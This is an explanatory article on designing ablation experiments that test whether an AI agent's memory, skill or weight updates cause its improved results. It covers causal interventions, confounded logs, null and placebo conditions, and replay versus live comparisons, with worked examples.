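# Ablation tests of whether an AI system's updates matter for its results

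## Update channels and the difference between watching and intervening

An update ablation tests whether the changes an AI system undergoes as it works cause its results or merely accompany them. These changes may be notes the system writes for later use, pieces of code it saves because they worked, or adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. The experimenter blocks or alters the changes, leaves everything else alone, and compares the results with those of the intact system.

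Suppose a software company runs a support agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads the results until it finishes its task. Each task is a customer's problem. Afterwards, the agent learns whether the problem has gone away and writes a short note on the problem and what fixed it, which is saved to a file. When a new problem comes in, a search picks the three notes that most resemble it and adds them to the model's prompt. The model's weights never change. Over 200 tasks, the file grows to 200 notes and the success rate rises from 50% to 65%. The notes may well have caused the improvement, but these figures don't show that they did.

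An agent's update channel is the route by which experience from a finished task enters stored state that affects its later behaviour. The update rule is the procedure that computes what to write to that state. In the support agent, the rule is a prompt instructing the model to summarise what just happened.

### The kinds of channel

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model with its weights and a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model). An agent can change either part. Changes to the weights are slow and expensive, but they tend to last and to affect everything the model does. Changes to the scaffold are quick and easier to undo.

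The support agent's notes are text memory: stored notes, records of past attempts or written advice that enter a language model's prompt while its weights stay fixed. A skill library is a close relative. It holds routines that the agent has worked out and kept, and Ren and colleagues give a learned routine for collecting wood as an example. They treat a skill as a stored update, and they add something that anyone planning an ablation needs to know, which is that the storage place varies. An agent may keep a skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, a piece of control logic, or a change in its weights. "We switched off the skills" therefore does not identify an experiment until somebody adds where the skills were. Ren and colleagues also separate acquiring a skill from running it. The agent changes when it saves the wood-collecting routine; when it runs the routine a week later, it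 collects wood and stays as it was. (Some skills do edit the agent itself, and for those the distinction is less clean.)

Fast weights are weights that a model changes while it processes an input. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the survey's authors, introduced the design in 1991. A "slow" network, which ordinary training has shaped, computes changes to the weights of a second network as the input arrives. In the simplest version the slow network produces a key vector k and a value vector v for each piece of input, and adds their outer product to a matrix W:

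W(t+1) = W(t) + v kᵀ

To read the matrix, the model multiplies it by a query vector q. The stored pair contributes v(k·q), so the better q matches k, the more of v comes back. The matrix is a memory in a fairly literal sense, though people can't read its contents as text. Ren and colleagues connect this with the attention mechanism in today's language models, whose cached keys and values act as an associative memory for as long as the context lasts.

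The remaining channel is continued training of the weights while the system runs. The usual update rule is a gradient step, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the weights, L is a measure of error, and η is the step size.

All of these channels have the same four stages.

| Channel | Writing | Storing | Reading | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | The model summarises a task | A file or database keeps the note | A search puts matching notes in the prompt | The model acts differently because of the note |
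| Skill library | The agent saves a routine that worked | A collection of code or instructions keeps it | The agent looks up a routine that fits the task | The agent runs or follows the routine |
| Fast weights | A learned rule computes a change for each piece of input | A matrix holds it, often only until the input ends | Later input passes through the matrix | The model's output shifts |
| Weight training | An optimiser takes a gradient step on new experience | The model's weights hold it | Every input passes through the new weights | The model's behaviour shifts |

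A channel can fail at any one of these stages while the others work. The agent may write excellent notes that the search never finds, or the search may find notes that then have no effect on the model's output. Unlike stored text, updated weights can't go unread, because every input passes through them whether or not they hold anything relevant. The uncertainty is whether the update changes the output.

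How long a change must last to count as an update is partly a matter of definition. Ren and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for durable changes and exclude the working state that an agent discards when a task ends, which seems to rule out fast weights that last for a single input. An ablation does not need that restriction, because the same comparison works on either timescale, but the experimenter does need to state what counts as part of the system. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, points out that a model altered by an outside trainer does not modify itself, whereas the model and its optimiser together do. The experiment is the same in both cases, but the experimenter can describe the result as self-modification only if the system includes the optimiser.

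### A model in two equations

Two equations describe all four kinds of channel:

M(t+1) = f(M(t), E(t))

Y(t) = g(M(t), X(t), noise)

t counts tasks, or pieces of input in the case of fast weights. M(t) is the state stored when task t begins, which may be the notes, the routines, the matrix or the weights. X(t) is the task and Y(t) is the outcome, for example 1 for solved and 0 for failed. E(t) is the experience the system takes from the task, such as the transcript of its attempt and any feedback. The noise is whatever varies between two attempts under the same conditions, mainly the language model's random sampling of words. f is the update rule, and g is the rest of the system at work on a task.

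Writing happens in f, storage in M, and both reading and use in g. An experiment that changes only f therefore cannot distinguish a note that the search never found from one that the model found but did not use, because Y stays the same in both cases.

The notation also omits a feedback loop. The system's attempt at task t depends on M(t) and produces E(t). A misleading note after task 3 can spoil the attempt at task 4, and with it the agent's next note. Small differences in M can grow or fade over a long sequence of tasks, and the outcomes of successive tasks are not independent.

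The equations assume that f stays fixed. Koch likewise distinguishes a system whose state changes under a constant law from one whose rules or mechanisms change. Some agents do change their rules, for instance by rewriting the prompt that tells them how to summarise. The equations still hold if that prompt counts as part of M, but then freezing M also freezes the prompt, and the result reflects the combined effect of the prompt and the rest of M.

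### Replacing a mechanism and setting a value

Judea Pearl's do-operator is the standard notation for an intervention. It is used in structural causal models, where each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. In *External Validity* (2015), do(x) means replacing the equation for a variable X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of an outcome Y after that change.

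P(Y | do(X = x)) differs from the ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | X = x). The conditional probability comes from counting outcomes in the recorded cases where X happened to equal x. To get the probability under do, one makes X equal x in every case, including those where it would have had a different value. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the intervention graphically as removing every arrow that points into X, so that whatever used to determine X no longer influences it.

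To reset the support agent's memory, the experimenter sets M(t) to some value m₀, perhaps an empty file, which is written do(M(t) = m₀). The reset doesn't change the update rule, so at the end of the task the rule computes M(t+1) = f(m₀, E(t)) and starts filling the file again.

A freeze is something else. The experimenter leaves the value of M alone and replaces the function f with "no change":

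M(t+1) = M(t)

A freeze keeps whatever the agent had stored by then, which the agent can still read, and sets nothing to a constant. The do-operator in its basic form assigns constants, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* allows any assignment to be replaced with another and treats a constant as just the most common choice. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) treats replacing an equation as an elementary intervention and fixing a value as a special case. In the vocabulary of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a reset is a hard intervention and a freeze is a soft one. That work also allows replacements that depend on the old mechanism. One example is moving the weights only half as far as the original update f would have moved them, which requires computing f first.

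Freezing an agent's memory and resetting it test different things. Suppose the agent writes one note per task and the experimenter intervenes just before task 51. By the end of task 100, the untouched agent has 100 notes. An agent whose memory was frozen has only the 50 from tasks 1 to 50, and an agent whose memory was reset to empty has only the 50 from tasks 51 to 100. Comparing the frozen agent with the untouched one tests what the later updates add to an existing stock of notes, while comparing the reset agent with the untouched one tests the effect of losing the early notes and starting over. A report that memory "was off for the second half" could mean either intervention, or it could mean that the agent stopped reading the file, which is an intervention on g.

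Freeze and reset coincide if the memory starts out empty, because freezing it before the first task and emptying it before every task give the same M throughout. The experiments can still differ, since, as *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* stresses, interventions through different mechanisms can hold a variable at the same value and still be different procedures in the real world. For example, an agent whose notes are erased before each task still spends time and money writing them, unlike an agent that cannot write notes. Choosing the null intervention that suits a given question is part of designing the experiment. The clause about keeping the rest of the model as it was is true by definition in the mathematics, but in a running system somebody has to check it.

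### Why the logs mislead

Since most agents keep logs, it is easy to judge a memory by comparing the tasks where the search returned a note with the tasks where it did not. This comparison can be very misleading, as an invented example shows.

An agent faces 100 common tasks and 100 rare ones. It solves 80% of the common tasks and 40% of the rare ones whether or not it is given a memory, so the memory has no effect. The search returns a memory on 80 of the common tasks but only 20 of the rare ones, as one would expect, since the agent has more notes from tasks that resemble the common ones.

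| | Common tasks solved | Rare tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned a memory | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| Search returned nothing | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48 of 100 |

The agent succeeds on 72% of tasks when it retrieves a memory and on 48% when it doesn't. The log is accurate, but the memories don't cause any of this 24-point gap. The gap comes from a confounder, a variable that affects both the chance of a retrieval and the chance of success. Here, that variable is how common the task is.

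The gap disappears when the experimenter controls retrieval. Whether the experimenter forces retrieval on all 200 tasks or blocks it on all of them, the agent solves 80 common tasks and 40 rare ones, or 60%. So P(success | memory) is 0.72, but P(success | do(memory)) and P(success | do(no memory)) are both 0.60.

Comparing tasks where an agent used its notes with tasks where it didn't can also make helpful notes look harmful. Suppose the notes raise success from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 30% to 40% on hard ones, but the agent searches them mostly when it is stuck. If it consults them on 20 of 100 easy tasks and 80 of 100 hard ones, it solves 50% of the tasks with notes and 70% of those without. The notes appear to lower success by 20 points, although they raise it by 10 on both kinds of task. Lange and Kording (2025) give a human example in *Causality in the human niche*. Students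 who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but it would be poor advice to tell a struggling student to spend less time on them.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reprints real data from a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate because doctors had chosen it more often for small stones, which are easier to treat.

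Their other case comes from the machine learning system that placed advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Users clicked on the second advertisement on a page 7.5% of the time when the system gave the top advertisement a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when it gave a low one, so a strong top advertisement seems to help the one below. But when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the second advertisement's predicted click rate, users in both groups clicked on it less often when the top advertisement's predicted rate was high (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). They think the user's intention explains the first pattern, because people who want to buy something click more on everything. They add that their reading of the split figures holds only if no other causal path is at work.

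That caveat limits splitting as a remedy. In the invented agent, the gap vanishes once someone thinks to separate common from rare tasks. But one can only split by a variable one has thought of and recorded, so a confounder nobody suspects will still bias the comparison. Lange and Kording stress that more data will not help either. With two million tasks instead of 200, the false gap would still be 24 points, only with a very narrow margin of error. Bottou and colleagues regard randomised experiments as arguably the only correct solution, since a coin flip is unrelated to any confounder, known or unknown.

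Bottou and colleagues report that experiments on advertisements typically take a couple of months each, and that advertisers are hard to separate into groups because several of them meet in every auction. A researcher with an agent and a set of test tasks can experiment much more easily. The 1988 editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* described the field as fortunate because its researchers can control so many factors, which makes it resemble physics and chemistry more than some other empirical sciences. The researcher can copy an agent, start both copies from the same state, give them the same tasks in the same order, and let only one of them update. But if the copies share a memory file, notes from the updating copy will reach the other one, and the two will be as hard to separate as the advertisers.

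Flipping the coin separately for each retrieval tests whether reading the current notes helps with the current task. It does not test the whole channel, because the agent keeps writing notes throughout, and after solving a task with a note's help it may write a better note for later tasks. To test the channel, the experimenter has to flip the coin once for each run and apply the result throughout, where a run is one full pass through a sequence of tasks from the initial state.

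### Where the word ablation comes from

In medicine, ablation is the removal of tissue. Brain researchers have long inferred what a region does from what a person or animal can no longer do after it is damaged. Koch mentions the lesion studies that linked the front of the brain with mental flexibility. In a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, some patients with frontal damage keep sorting by the old rule. He adds that such errors do not by themselves identify what has changed in the patient, which requires separate measures of associative learning and of how the patient represents the rule. Much the same caution applies to machines.

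Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding systems. Engineers knew what each of the many parts of these systems was for, but not how much it contributed to the whole. They could find out by removing a part and measuring the loss in performance. This works only if the system can still function without the part. If it cannot, researchers replace the part with a crude substitute, such as an exhaustive search instead of a clever one. By around 1990, researchers in explanation-based learning, in which a program generalises from worked examples, were routinely comparing a learning system with a similar system that did not learn, which is effectively an update ablation, though they did not call it that.

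The same division between watching and intervening now appears throughout research on the insides of neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods into those that observe a network's activity and those that alter the network or its input to study causes.

### Rising curves and growing memories

The support agent's success rate rose from 50% to 65% while it was writing notes. This is an observation, like the log that gave 72% and 48%, and other things were changing at the same time. The later tasks may have been easier. The company may have repaired a faulty tool or moved the agent to a newer model in the fourth week, and customers may have learned to describe their problems better. Files that the agent left in its working directory may also have helped, which would be a real effect of experience but through a different channel from the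 notes.

A growing memory is even weaker evidence. The length of the file is evidence only about f, because an agent that writes one note per task will have 200 notes after 200 tasks even if a bug makes every search come back empty. Designers' diagrams can mislead in the same way, since they nearly always include an arrow from the memory to the model. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) discusses causal graphs with unused arrows, which represent influences that the underlying equations permit but do not contain. An agent's diagram may well have such an arrow between the notes and the answer. Reporting how far the weights have moved in training doesn't help either, because they can move a long way without affecting the tasks in question.

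Testing whether the notes caused the improvement requires a second arm, meaning another version of the system to compare against. In this arm, a copy of the support agent works through the same 200 tasks under the same conditions, but with its memory frozen from the start. If its success rate also climbs from 50% to 65%, the notes did not contribute to the climb. A flat success rate can also mislead. If the tasks get harder over time, the live agent might stay at 50% while the frozen copy falls to 35%. The notes would then be adding fifteen percentage points by the end, even though the live agent's success rate never changed.

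## Choosing the question and the null condition

The experimenter can build the second arm in several ways. One is to freeze a copy of the support agent from the start. Others are to give the copy an empty notes section, notes about houseplants or another agent's file, or to let it write notes and then throw them away. These arms will probably have different success rates, so "the memory adds ten points" means little unless we know which arm was used for comparison. The right arm depends on the question, and "does the update matter?" can mean at least four things.

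### Four meanings of "does the update matter?"

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a memory wants to know whether it helps at all. The relevant test compares the complete agent with one that has no notes, no search and no note-writing. The difference in their results reflects the remembered facts as well as the extra model calls and longer prompt that usually come with a memory.

These extras can account for much of a measured gain. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second model that monitors an agent's work, keeps a bank of facts and past attempts, and sometimes injects a reminder. On simulated customer-service conversations, this raised success from 57.5% to 64.3%, averaged over three kinds of business. When the second model gave advice without the bank, success was still 61.0%, so about half of the gain did not require the bank. If the average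 is weighted by the number of tasks, success was 55.0% without the second model, 60.8% with its advice alone, and 61.2% with the bank as well, so the bank accounts for even less of the gain.

A researcher who claims that an agent learns from experience needs to know whether the content of the memory helps. The comparison arm then needs something that resembles the memory but lacks its information. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, studied systems that turn a document into vectors, which a language model reads in place of the text. They trained one module that fed the model the same vector whatever the document was. Zeroing that vector lowered the score on questions about scientific papers by 5.73 points of F1, a measure of word overlap with the accepted answer. The vector could not have held any fact about the paper, so training must have found an input that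 made the model answer better in general. Blanking a real memory can remove a benefit of this kind along with the information. (It can also hurt a system that would have done better had its designers trained it without any memory, a problem for a later section.)

The notes' content can also improve results for a reason the experiment isn't meant to measure. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that if the model writing the notes sees the test's correct answers, it can copy them down. Freezing the memory afterwards doesn't fix the experiment, because the answers are already in the file.

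The designer of an update rule has a narrower question, which is whether the rule beats a simpler one. For this reason, Jarmak argues that a test of memory needs at least three arms: one with the proposed memory, one with no written memory, and one that reuses the raw trajectories, the unedited records of earlier attempts. If the support agent does better with its summarised notes than with nothing, the summarising may have helped, or the notes may simply have kept a useful command from the old transcript. If the agent does just as well with the raw transcripts, past information helps and the summarising prompt has added nothing measurable. Jarmak takes the two control arms from SkillEvolBench, a 2026 benchmark for agent memory, and grades the general recommendation as "directional" evidence because nobody has tested the whole protocol on large software projects.

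Jarmak adds that the main comparison should cover only tasks for which the memory could have returned something relevant, with the result on all tasks reported separately. The experimenter has to apply the same selection to every arm and fix it before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise the comparison is misleading in the same way as the log comparison.

The last question is whether continued updating beats a snapshot. If it doesn't, the software company can let the agent write notes for a month, have a person check them once, and then leave the file alone, which is cheaper and much easier to audit. The snapshot may be the memory as it stood at some point in the run, or a memory written in one go from all the feedback collected so far. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of the second type. The two kinds of snapshot can differ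 because an agent that updates as it goes also uses its early notes while collecting the later feedback.

The four questions can have different answers for the same agent. Its memory might help a great deal, mostly because of its content, while summarising adds nothing over raw transcripts and the notes stop improving after the first fifty tasks.

### A catalogue of null interventions

A null intervention is a setting of the update channel meant to remove the channel's contribution and leave the rest of the system unchanged. (Wu and colleagues instead use the phrase for their second model's decision to stay silent, which is ordinary behaviour of the intact system.) The table compares each intervention with the live system.

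| Null intervention | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | The agent neither writes nor reads notes | Model, tools, tasks | Does having the channel help? |
| Freeze | Writing stops at a chosen task | The notes stored by then, search, prompt | Does continued updating beat a snapshot? |
| Sham update | The system computes each update and discards it | The calls, time and money that updating takes | Does having the channel help, beyond the extra calls? |
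| Empty slot | The search returns nothing | Note-writing, the search call, the heading in the prompt | Does the content help, counting its length? |
| Placebo content | Irrelevant text replaces the notes | Length, format and position | Does the content help? |
| Shuffle | Steps inside a note change order | The words of the note | Does the order within the content help? |
| Swap | Another run's memory replaces this one's | Size, format, number of updates | Does content specific to this run help? |
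| Reset | The memory returns to its starting value | Update rule, search, prompt | Does having the earlier stock of notes help? |
| Roll back | The memory returns to an earlier state | Everything written before that state | Did the updates since then help? |
| Erase one item | One note disappears | All the other notes | Does this piece of content help? |

None of the ten shows whether an update rule beats a simpler one. Testing that requires a separate arm that uses the simpler rule, such as storing raw transcripts.

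Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, define freezing, swapping, resetting and rolling back with unusual care. They propose an architecture whose two stores are a small set of adjustable weights and a memory of structured records, and want to intervene on one store without disturbing the other. By September 2026 they had not measured the effect of either store in this way, so their definitions specify experiments but provide no evidence about the results.

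A frozen agent can still read its store but skips the computation needed for updates. An agent with sham updates does that computation without receiving any real updates. Cheng and colleagues run both controls on a coding agent that revises a short written skill between rounds of tasks. Their "Static" arm never proposes a revision. Their "Frozen-compute" arm calls the model that writes revisions and runs all the tests used to decide whether to accept one, but never installs one.

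Whether this difference matters depends on when the update happens. If the support agent writes its note after closing the ticket, a discarded note shouldn't change anything, and a gap between the frozen and sham arms is a sign of chance or a leak, such as a file that the note-writing step left in the working directory. If the agent drafts the note while the ticket is open, the drafting itself may help it notice a mistake.

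#### Interventions on what the model reads

Removing content by leaving its slot empty has two weaknesses. A line such as "no relevant notes found" still gives the model information, and the model may treat the problem as new and work more cautiously. The empty slot also makes the prompt shorter. Jarmak makes the same point about deleting a skill, which removes guidance and shortens the context at once.

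Placebo content should be as long as the content it replaces. *VibeMemBench* (2026) describes a control in which coding agents received a short passage about a woman who cooks dumplings at weekends and a cat asleep on a sofa, in place of experience from earlier programming tasks. None of the three models tested did better with this passage than with no memory. However, *VibeMemBench* acknowledges that the passage and the real records differed in length, so the control is better evidence about the effect of having some text present than about the effect of length.

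*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) uses two placebos: bland statements about art and literature, and strings of punctuation. Both appear under the usual heading, which labels them as experience from a similar task and includes an instruction to use them. Keeping the heading holds the instruction constant but gives the model false information. A model that follows the instruction may do worse because it tries to use the punctuation, which would make the real notes look more useful than they are.

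A placebo may also have effects of its own, so it is worth comparing with no memory too. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports this check in an audit of which news outlets AI agents cite. Across six models, a stored memory about houseplants had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes. But one model, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 points more often with the houseplant memory than without it (p = 0.022, uncorrected). This difference may be due to chance, since one or two of the thirty comparisons (six models by five outcomes) would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if the memory had no effect. If the effect were real, the houseplant memory would be a poor baseline for that model.

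Shuffling keeps every word but scrambles the order. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* permutes the steps within each recorded attempt, which tests whether the agent relies on their sequence. The term is not standard, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses "shuffled" for memory transplanted from a different task, which is a swap.

Swapping in a memory from another run is the most realistic placebo, because the text really is a memory. A matched memory has been through as many updates as the live one and has files of the same age and size, so it rules out explanations based on those properties, which an empty memory cannot. Zou and Donz ask that the experimenter choose the donor without regard to how the recipient would perform, match it on format and number of updates, and make sure that it contains nothing about the recipient's own tasks. Even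 then, the result depends on the donor. If the donor is another run of the same support agent on different tickets, its notes still describe the same product and may well help. A donor from a company that sells something else would make the agent's own notes look far more valuable.

*Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) audits models that recall earlier parts of a video. Giving a model a wrong memory may change both the identity and the general context, so this test alone cannot show which of them mattered. The audit therefore adds a memory that keeps the typical statistics but has no specific identity, and another with no content.

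Oh and colleagues found that even a wrong memory can raise a model's score. They tested xRAG, which compresses a retrieved passage into a single vector, on trivia questions. The model scored 19.38 F1 with no document, 24.78 with the vector from another question's passage, and 29.88 with the vector from the right passage. About half of the gain over no document therefore did not require the right passage. The researchers could not establish that the wrong passage made outputs more likely to contain an accepted answer, so it may have changed the wording of the answers more than their correctness.

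#### Interventions on the store

Resetting, rolling back and erasing change the stored state, and the usual danger is that some of the old state survives. Zou and Donz list several invalid shortcuts, such as clearing the search index but leaving the records in place. For weights, restoring the old values but keeping the optimiser's running averages of past gradients makes the next step start from a state the system was never in. A cache can defeat any of these interventions. If the process keeps reading a cached copy of the old notes, the arm labelled "reset" is really a live arm, and the experimenter will conclude that the notes made no difference.

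A rollback is useful when something seems to have gone wrong. If the support agent's success rate drops after task 120, the experimenter can restore the file from task 119, keep everything else as it is, and see whether the rate recovers. Freezing the file after a rollback gives a snapshot arm.

Erasing a single note tests the smallest unit, but the result is easy to misread. The support agent's search returns the three best matches, so deleting the best one brings in the fourth-best, and the agent still gets three notes. If two notes record the same fix, deleting only one has no effect, although deleting both would. A note from task 90 may also repeat what the agent read in a note from task 12, so the information remains after the earlier note is deleted. Jarmak describes the same problem in privacy, where a deleted fact can remain in summaries, caches and search indexes built from it, and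 recommends recording which items derive from which so that a deletion can reach them all.

### Five arms and four differences

This invented example combines several of these arms. The support agent now drafts its note before it closes each ticket. It works through 200 tasks, and the experimenter scores only tasks 101 to 200. The percentages are averages over many runs, because gaps of two or three points could easily arise by chance in a single run of 100 scored tasks.

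The arm without memory writes and reads nothing. The sham arm drafts a note for every ticket and discards it. The placebo arm also drafts and discards notes, but it searches a file of irrelevant ones. The snapshot arm stores its notes during the first half of the run, tasks 1 to 100. From task 101 it can still read them, but it discards each new draft. The live arm shares the snapshot arm's first half and then continues to store new notes.

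| Arm | Success on tasks 101–200 | Gain over the row above | What the row adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | | |
| Sham update | 52% | 2 points | Drafting a note on each ticket |
| Placebo content | 54% | 2 points | Text in the notes section |
| Snapshot frozen at the midpoint | 60% | 6 points | Real notes from tasks 1–100 |
| Live | 63% | 3 points | Notes from task 101 onwards |

Having the channel adds 13 points, the difference between the first and last rows. The content of the early notes adds 6 points, or 9 if the later notes are included, and continued updating adds 3. The other 4 of the 13 points don't depend on anything the agent remembered. It would be accurate to report either that memory adds 13 points or that continued learning adds 3. The effect of the summarising prompt is still unknown. If a sixth arm stored raw transcripts throughout and scored 62%, the prompt would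 account for one point.

The four gains would add up to 13 whatever the three middle arms scored, because each middle arm's score is added once and subtracted once. The total therefore doesn't check the experiment. Oh and colleagues derive a similar identity for their document vectors, in which the loss from zeroing a document memory equals the benefit of document content over a constant vector plus the benefit of the constant vector over zero. They point out that the identity provides no further test of whether the model used the document.

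The split makes sense only if each arm differs from the one before it in a single respect, which is easiest to get wrong in the snapshot arm. An ordinary freeze would stop the drafting as well as the updates. Suppose that stopping the drafting lowers the score by two points, as it does for an agent without memory, so the snapshot arm scores 58% instead of 60%. The gains would then be 2, 2, 4 and 5 points. Continued updating would look more valuable than the content of the early notes, even though the agent and its notes are unchanged, because two of the five points credited to updating would come from the drafting.

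The order in which components are added also matters. The two points for drafting in the table are its effect when added first, to an agent with no notes. Measuring its effect when added last, to an agent that already has notes, would require an arm with the notes from tasks 1 to 100 but no drafting, which the experiment did not include.

| | No notes | Notes from tasks 1–100 |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 50% | not tested |
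| Drafting | 52% | 60% |

If the missing arm scored 58%, drafting would add two points with or without the notes, and their order would not matter. But the arm might score 60%, because the notes already prevent the mistakes that drafting catches. Drafting would then add two points without the notes and nothing with them. The notes would add 10 points if they came first and 8 if they came after drafting, and both ways of splitting the gain are correct. Zou and Donz measure this by the interaction, which is the score with both parts, minus the score with each part alone, plus the score with neither. Here that is 60 − 52 − 60 + 50 = −2. They call it substitution when two useful parts overlap like this, and complementarity when two parts together add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

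Jarmak gives a practical version of the same warning. If retrieval helps only when a summariser compresses its output, then removing retrieval from the full system measures retrieval's value only with that summariser present. An experimenter who can run only a few arms should choose the order based on the decision the results will inform. The company deciding whether to stop updating needs the last step of the table, measured on the agent as it actually runs.

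### Live comparison and replay

The five-arm example is a live comparison because each arm runs on its own. Once the arms separate, they have different experience to learn from, because notes affect attempts and attempts affect later notes. A live comparison measures the total effect, including whatever a good note contributes to later notes. This total is usually the right measure for a company choosing between two agents.

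Comparing agents that each build memory from their own runs is less suitable for judging an update rule. Suppose one support agent stores summaries, another stores raw transcripts, and the first scores four points higher over tasks 101 to 200. Its summaries may be better notes, or they may have been only slightly better early on, after which the agent solved more tickets and had more successes to write about.

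Replay separates the two. The experimenter records the experience from one run, E*(1) to E*(100), and feeds the same recording to both rules:

M_A(t+1) = f_A(M_A(t), E*(t))

M_B(t+1) = f_B(M_B(t), E*(t))

This produces two memories from identical material. The experimenter freezes both and tests them on the same later tasks. If the summaries now lead by one point, the rule alone accounts for a small advantage on this recording, and most of the four-point lead probably came from the feedback loop. This is uncertain because another recording could give a different gap.

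The recording also biases the comparison between rules. It contains only what its own agent tried, so no rule can learn from a fix that agent never attempted. Suppose a rule keeps a note only if the agent later cites it. The recorded agent never saw the notes, so it never cites them, and the rule discards them all and looks useless in the replay.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a skill learned on one family of programming bugs does harm when the agent applies it to others. They first did this by replaying eight recorded runs without running the model again. In each run, the agent had adopted a rule for boundary errors in the first round. For boundary tasks they took the archived program written with the rule, and for all other tasks the archived program written without it. The average score on hidden tests rose from 0.713, with the rule in use everywhere, to 0.816. Only the assignment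 of skills to tasks had changed, so it explains the whole difference. They then ran 27 live sequences, in which later skills could develop differently depending on whether skills were used everywhere or only on their own family. Keeping skills to their own family was better by 0.063. The difference between the replay and live gains doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the live sequences also presented the task families in other orders.

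Some designs hold even more fixed, and others less. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* describes replacing a memory's content at the moment the model reads it, with the query, the number of entries and all earlier computation unchanged. This measures the memory's direct effect at that step and excludes any effect through earlier reads. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* reports an experiment that falls between replay and a fully live comparison. It copies a run just after the system first replaces the agent's context, gives the copies intact, blank or transplanted memory files, and lets each continue. Because the copies run separately from then on, the drop in success (14.1 points for blank files and 11.5 for transplanted ones) includes the later consequences of that one change.

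Live arms can also come to differ for reasons unrelated to learning. Zou and Donz describe an updating arm that gets another attempt whenever its feedback is poor, while the comparison arm gets a fixed number of attempts. The final scores then combine the effect of the updates with that of the extra attempts. Setting the stopping rule for both arms beforehand avoids this problem.

With a software agent, using both methods takes little extra effort because the live run supplies the transcripts for the replay. If the results differ on which update rule is better, the live result is the better guide to performance in deployment on similar tasks, and the replay helps explain it.

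## Testing whether an agent's continued memory updates help

To separate the benefit of having a memory from the benefit of continuing to update it, an experiment needs to compare an agent that keeps updating its memory, one whose memory is frozen and one without memory on the same later tasks. Adding a fourth agent with sham updates tests whether the update calls themselves matter. Published experiments rarely include all four. Among those from 2026 that include some of them, the advantage of a live memory over a frozen one ranges from zero to 46%. Most of this variation seems to come from how much of the later work was new to the agent when its memory was frozen.

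### A stream of code repairs

Cheng and colleagues, whose replay of recorded runs appears in the last section, built a stream of small broken programs for a coding agent to repair. The programs fall into nine families, such as boundary errors and ordering errors. Each of the 12 rounds uses one family, so three families appear twice. In each round, the agent repairs four programs and receives the results of the visible tests. The same model, now acting as an editor, uses those results to propose a new skill, a piece of advice of up to 360 characters. The agent then repairs four more programs twice, once with the old skill and once with the new one. An automatic gate compares the results, including those on tests hidden from both the agent and the editor. The gate accepts the new skill only if the skill clearly improves repairs in the current family and does not noticeably worsen them in families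 from earlier rounds.

The researchers score the agent before the first round and after each of the 12 rounds, always on the same nine hidden programs, one per family. These scores never reach the agent, the editor or the gate, which keeps measurement separate from learning. Since the nine programs don't change, a rising score can't be due to easier tasks. The main measure is the average of the 13 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

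The Static arm averaged 0.775 over eight streams. The live agent, which applied its current skill to every task, averaged 0.713, so updating appeared harmful in this comparison. But it appeared helpful in the replay, which used the same skills only for boundary tasks and averaged 0.816.

The scores for each family explain the reversal. All eight streams began with boundary errors, and in each one the gate accepted the first skill and rejected every later one. That skill raised the boundary score by 0.398, which adds 0.044 to the overall score because boundary errors are one of nine families. The same skill lowered scores by 0.112 across the other eight families, with the largest drop, 0.461, in missing values. The gate couldn't detect this harm because there were no earlier families to check in the first round. Comparing a live arm with a frozen one therefore tests both the notes and the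 rule for using them, so a poor rule can make a good note look harmful.

Each family appeared first in three of the 27 live streams. Across these streams, the agent with family-specific skills averaged 0.848, compared with 0.793 for Static. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.040 to 0.071, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent with one global skill scored 0.785, which is indistinguishable from Static's score.

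Static is frozen from the start, so these results are about whether learning helps at all. The closest control for continued updating is an agent that keeps its initial skill for the whole stream, collects the visible feedback, and writes skills for all nine families at the end. On a separate bank of test programs, this control scored 0.820, and the agent that learned along the way scored 0.862. Cheng and colleagues read this as support for learning and using skills during the stream. That may be right, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the sequential agent made 12 proposals per stream and the control made nine. The extra proposals gave the sequential agent a second chance at a skill for any family that appeared twice.

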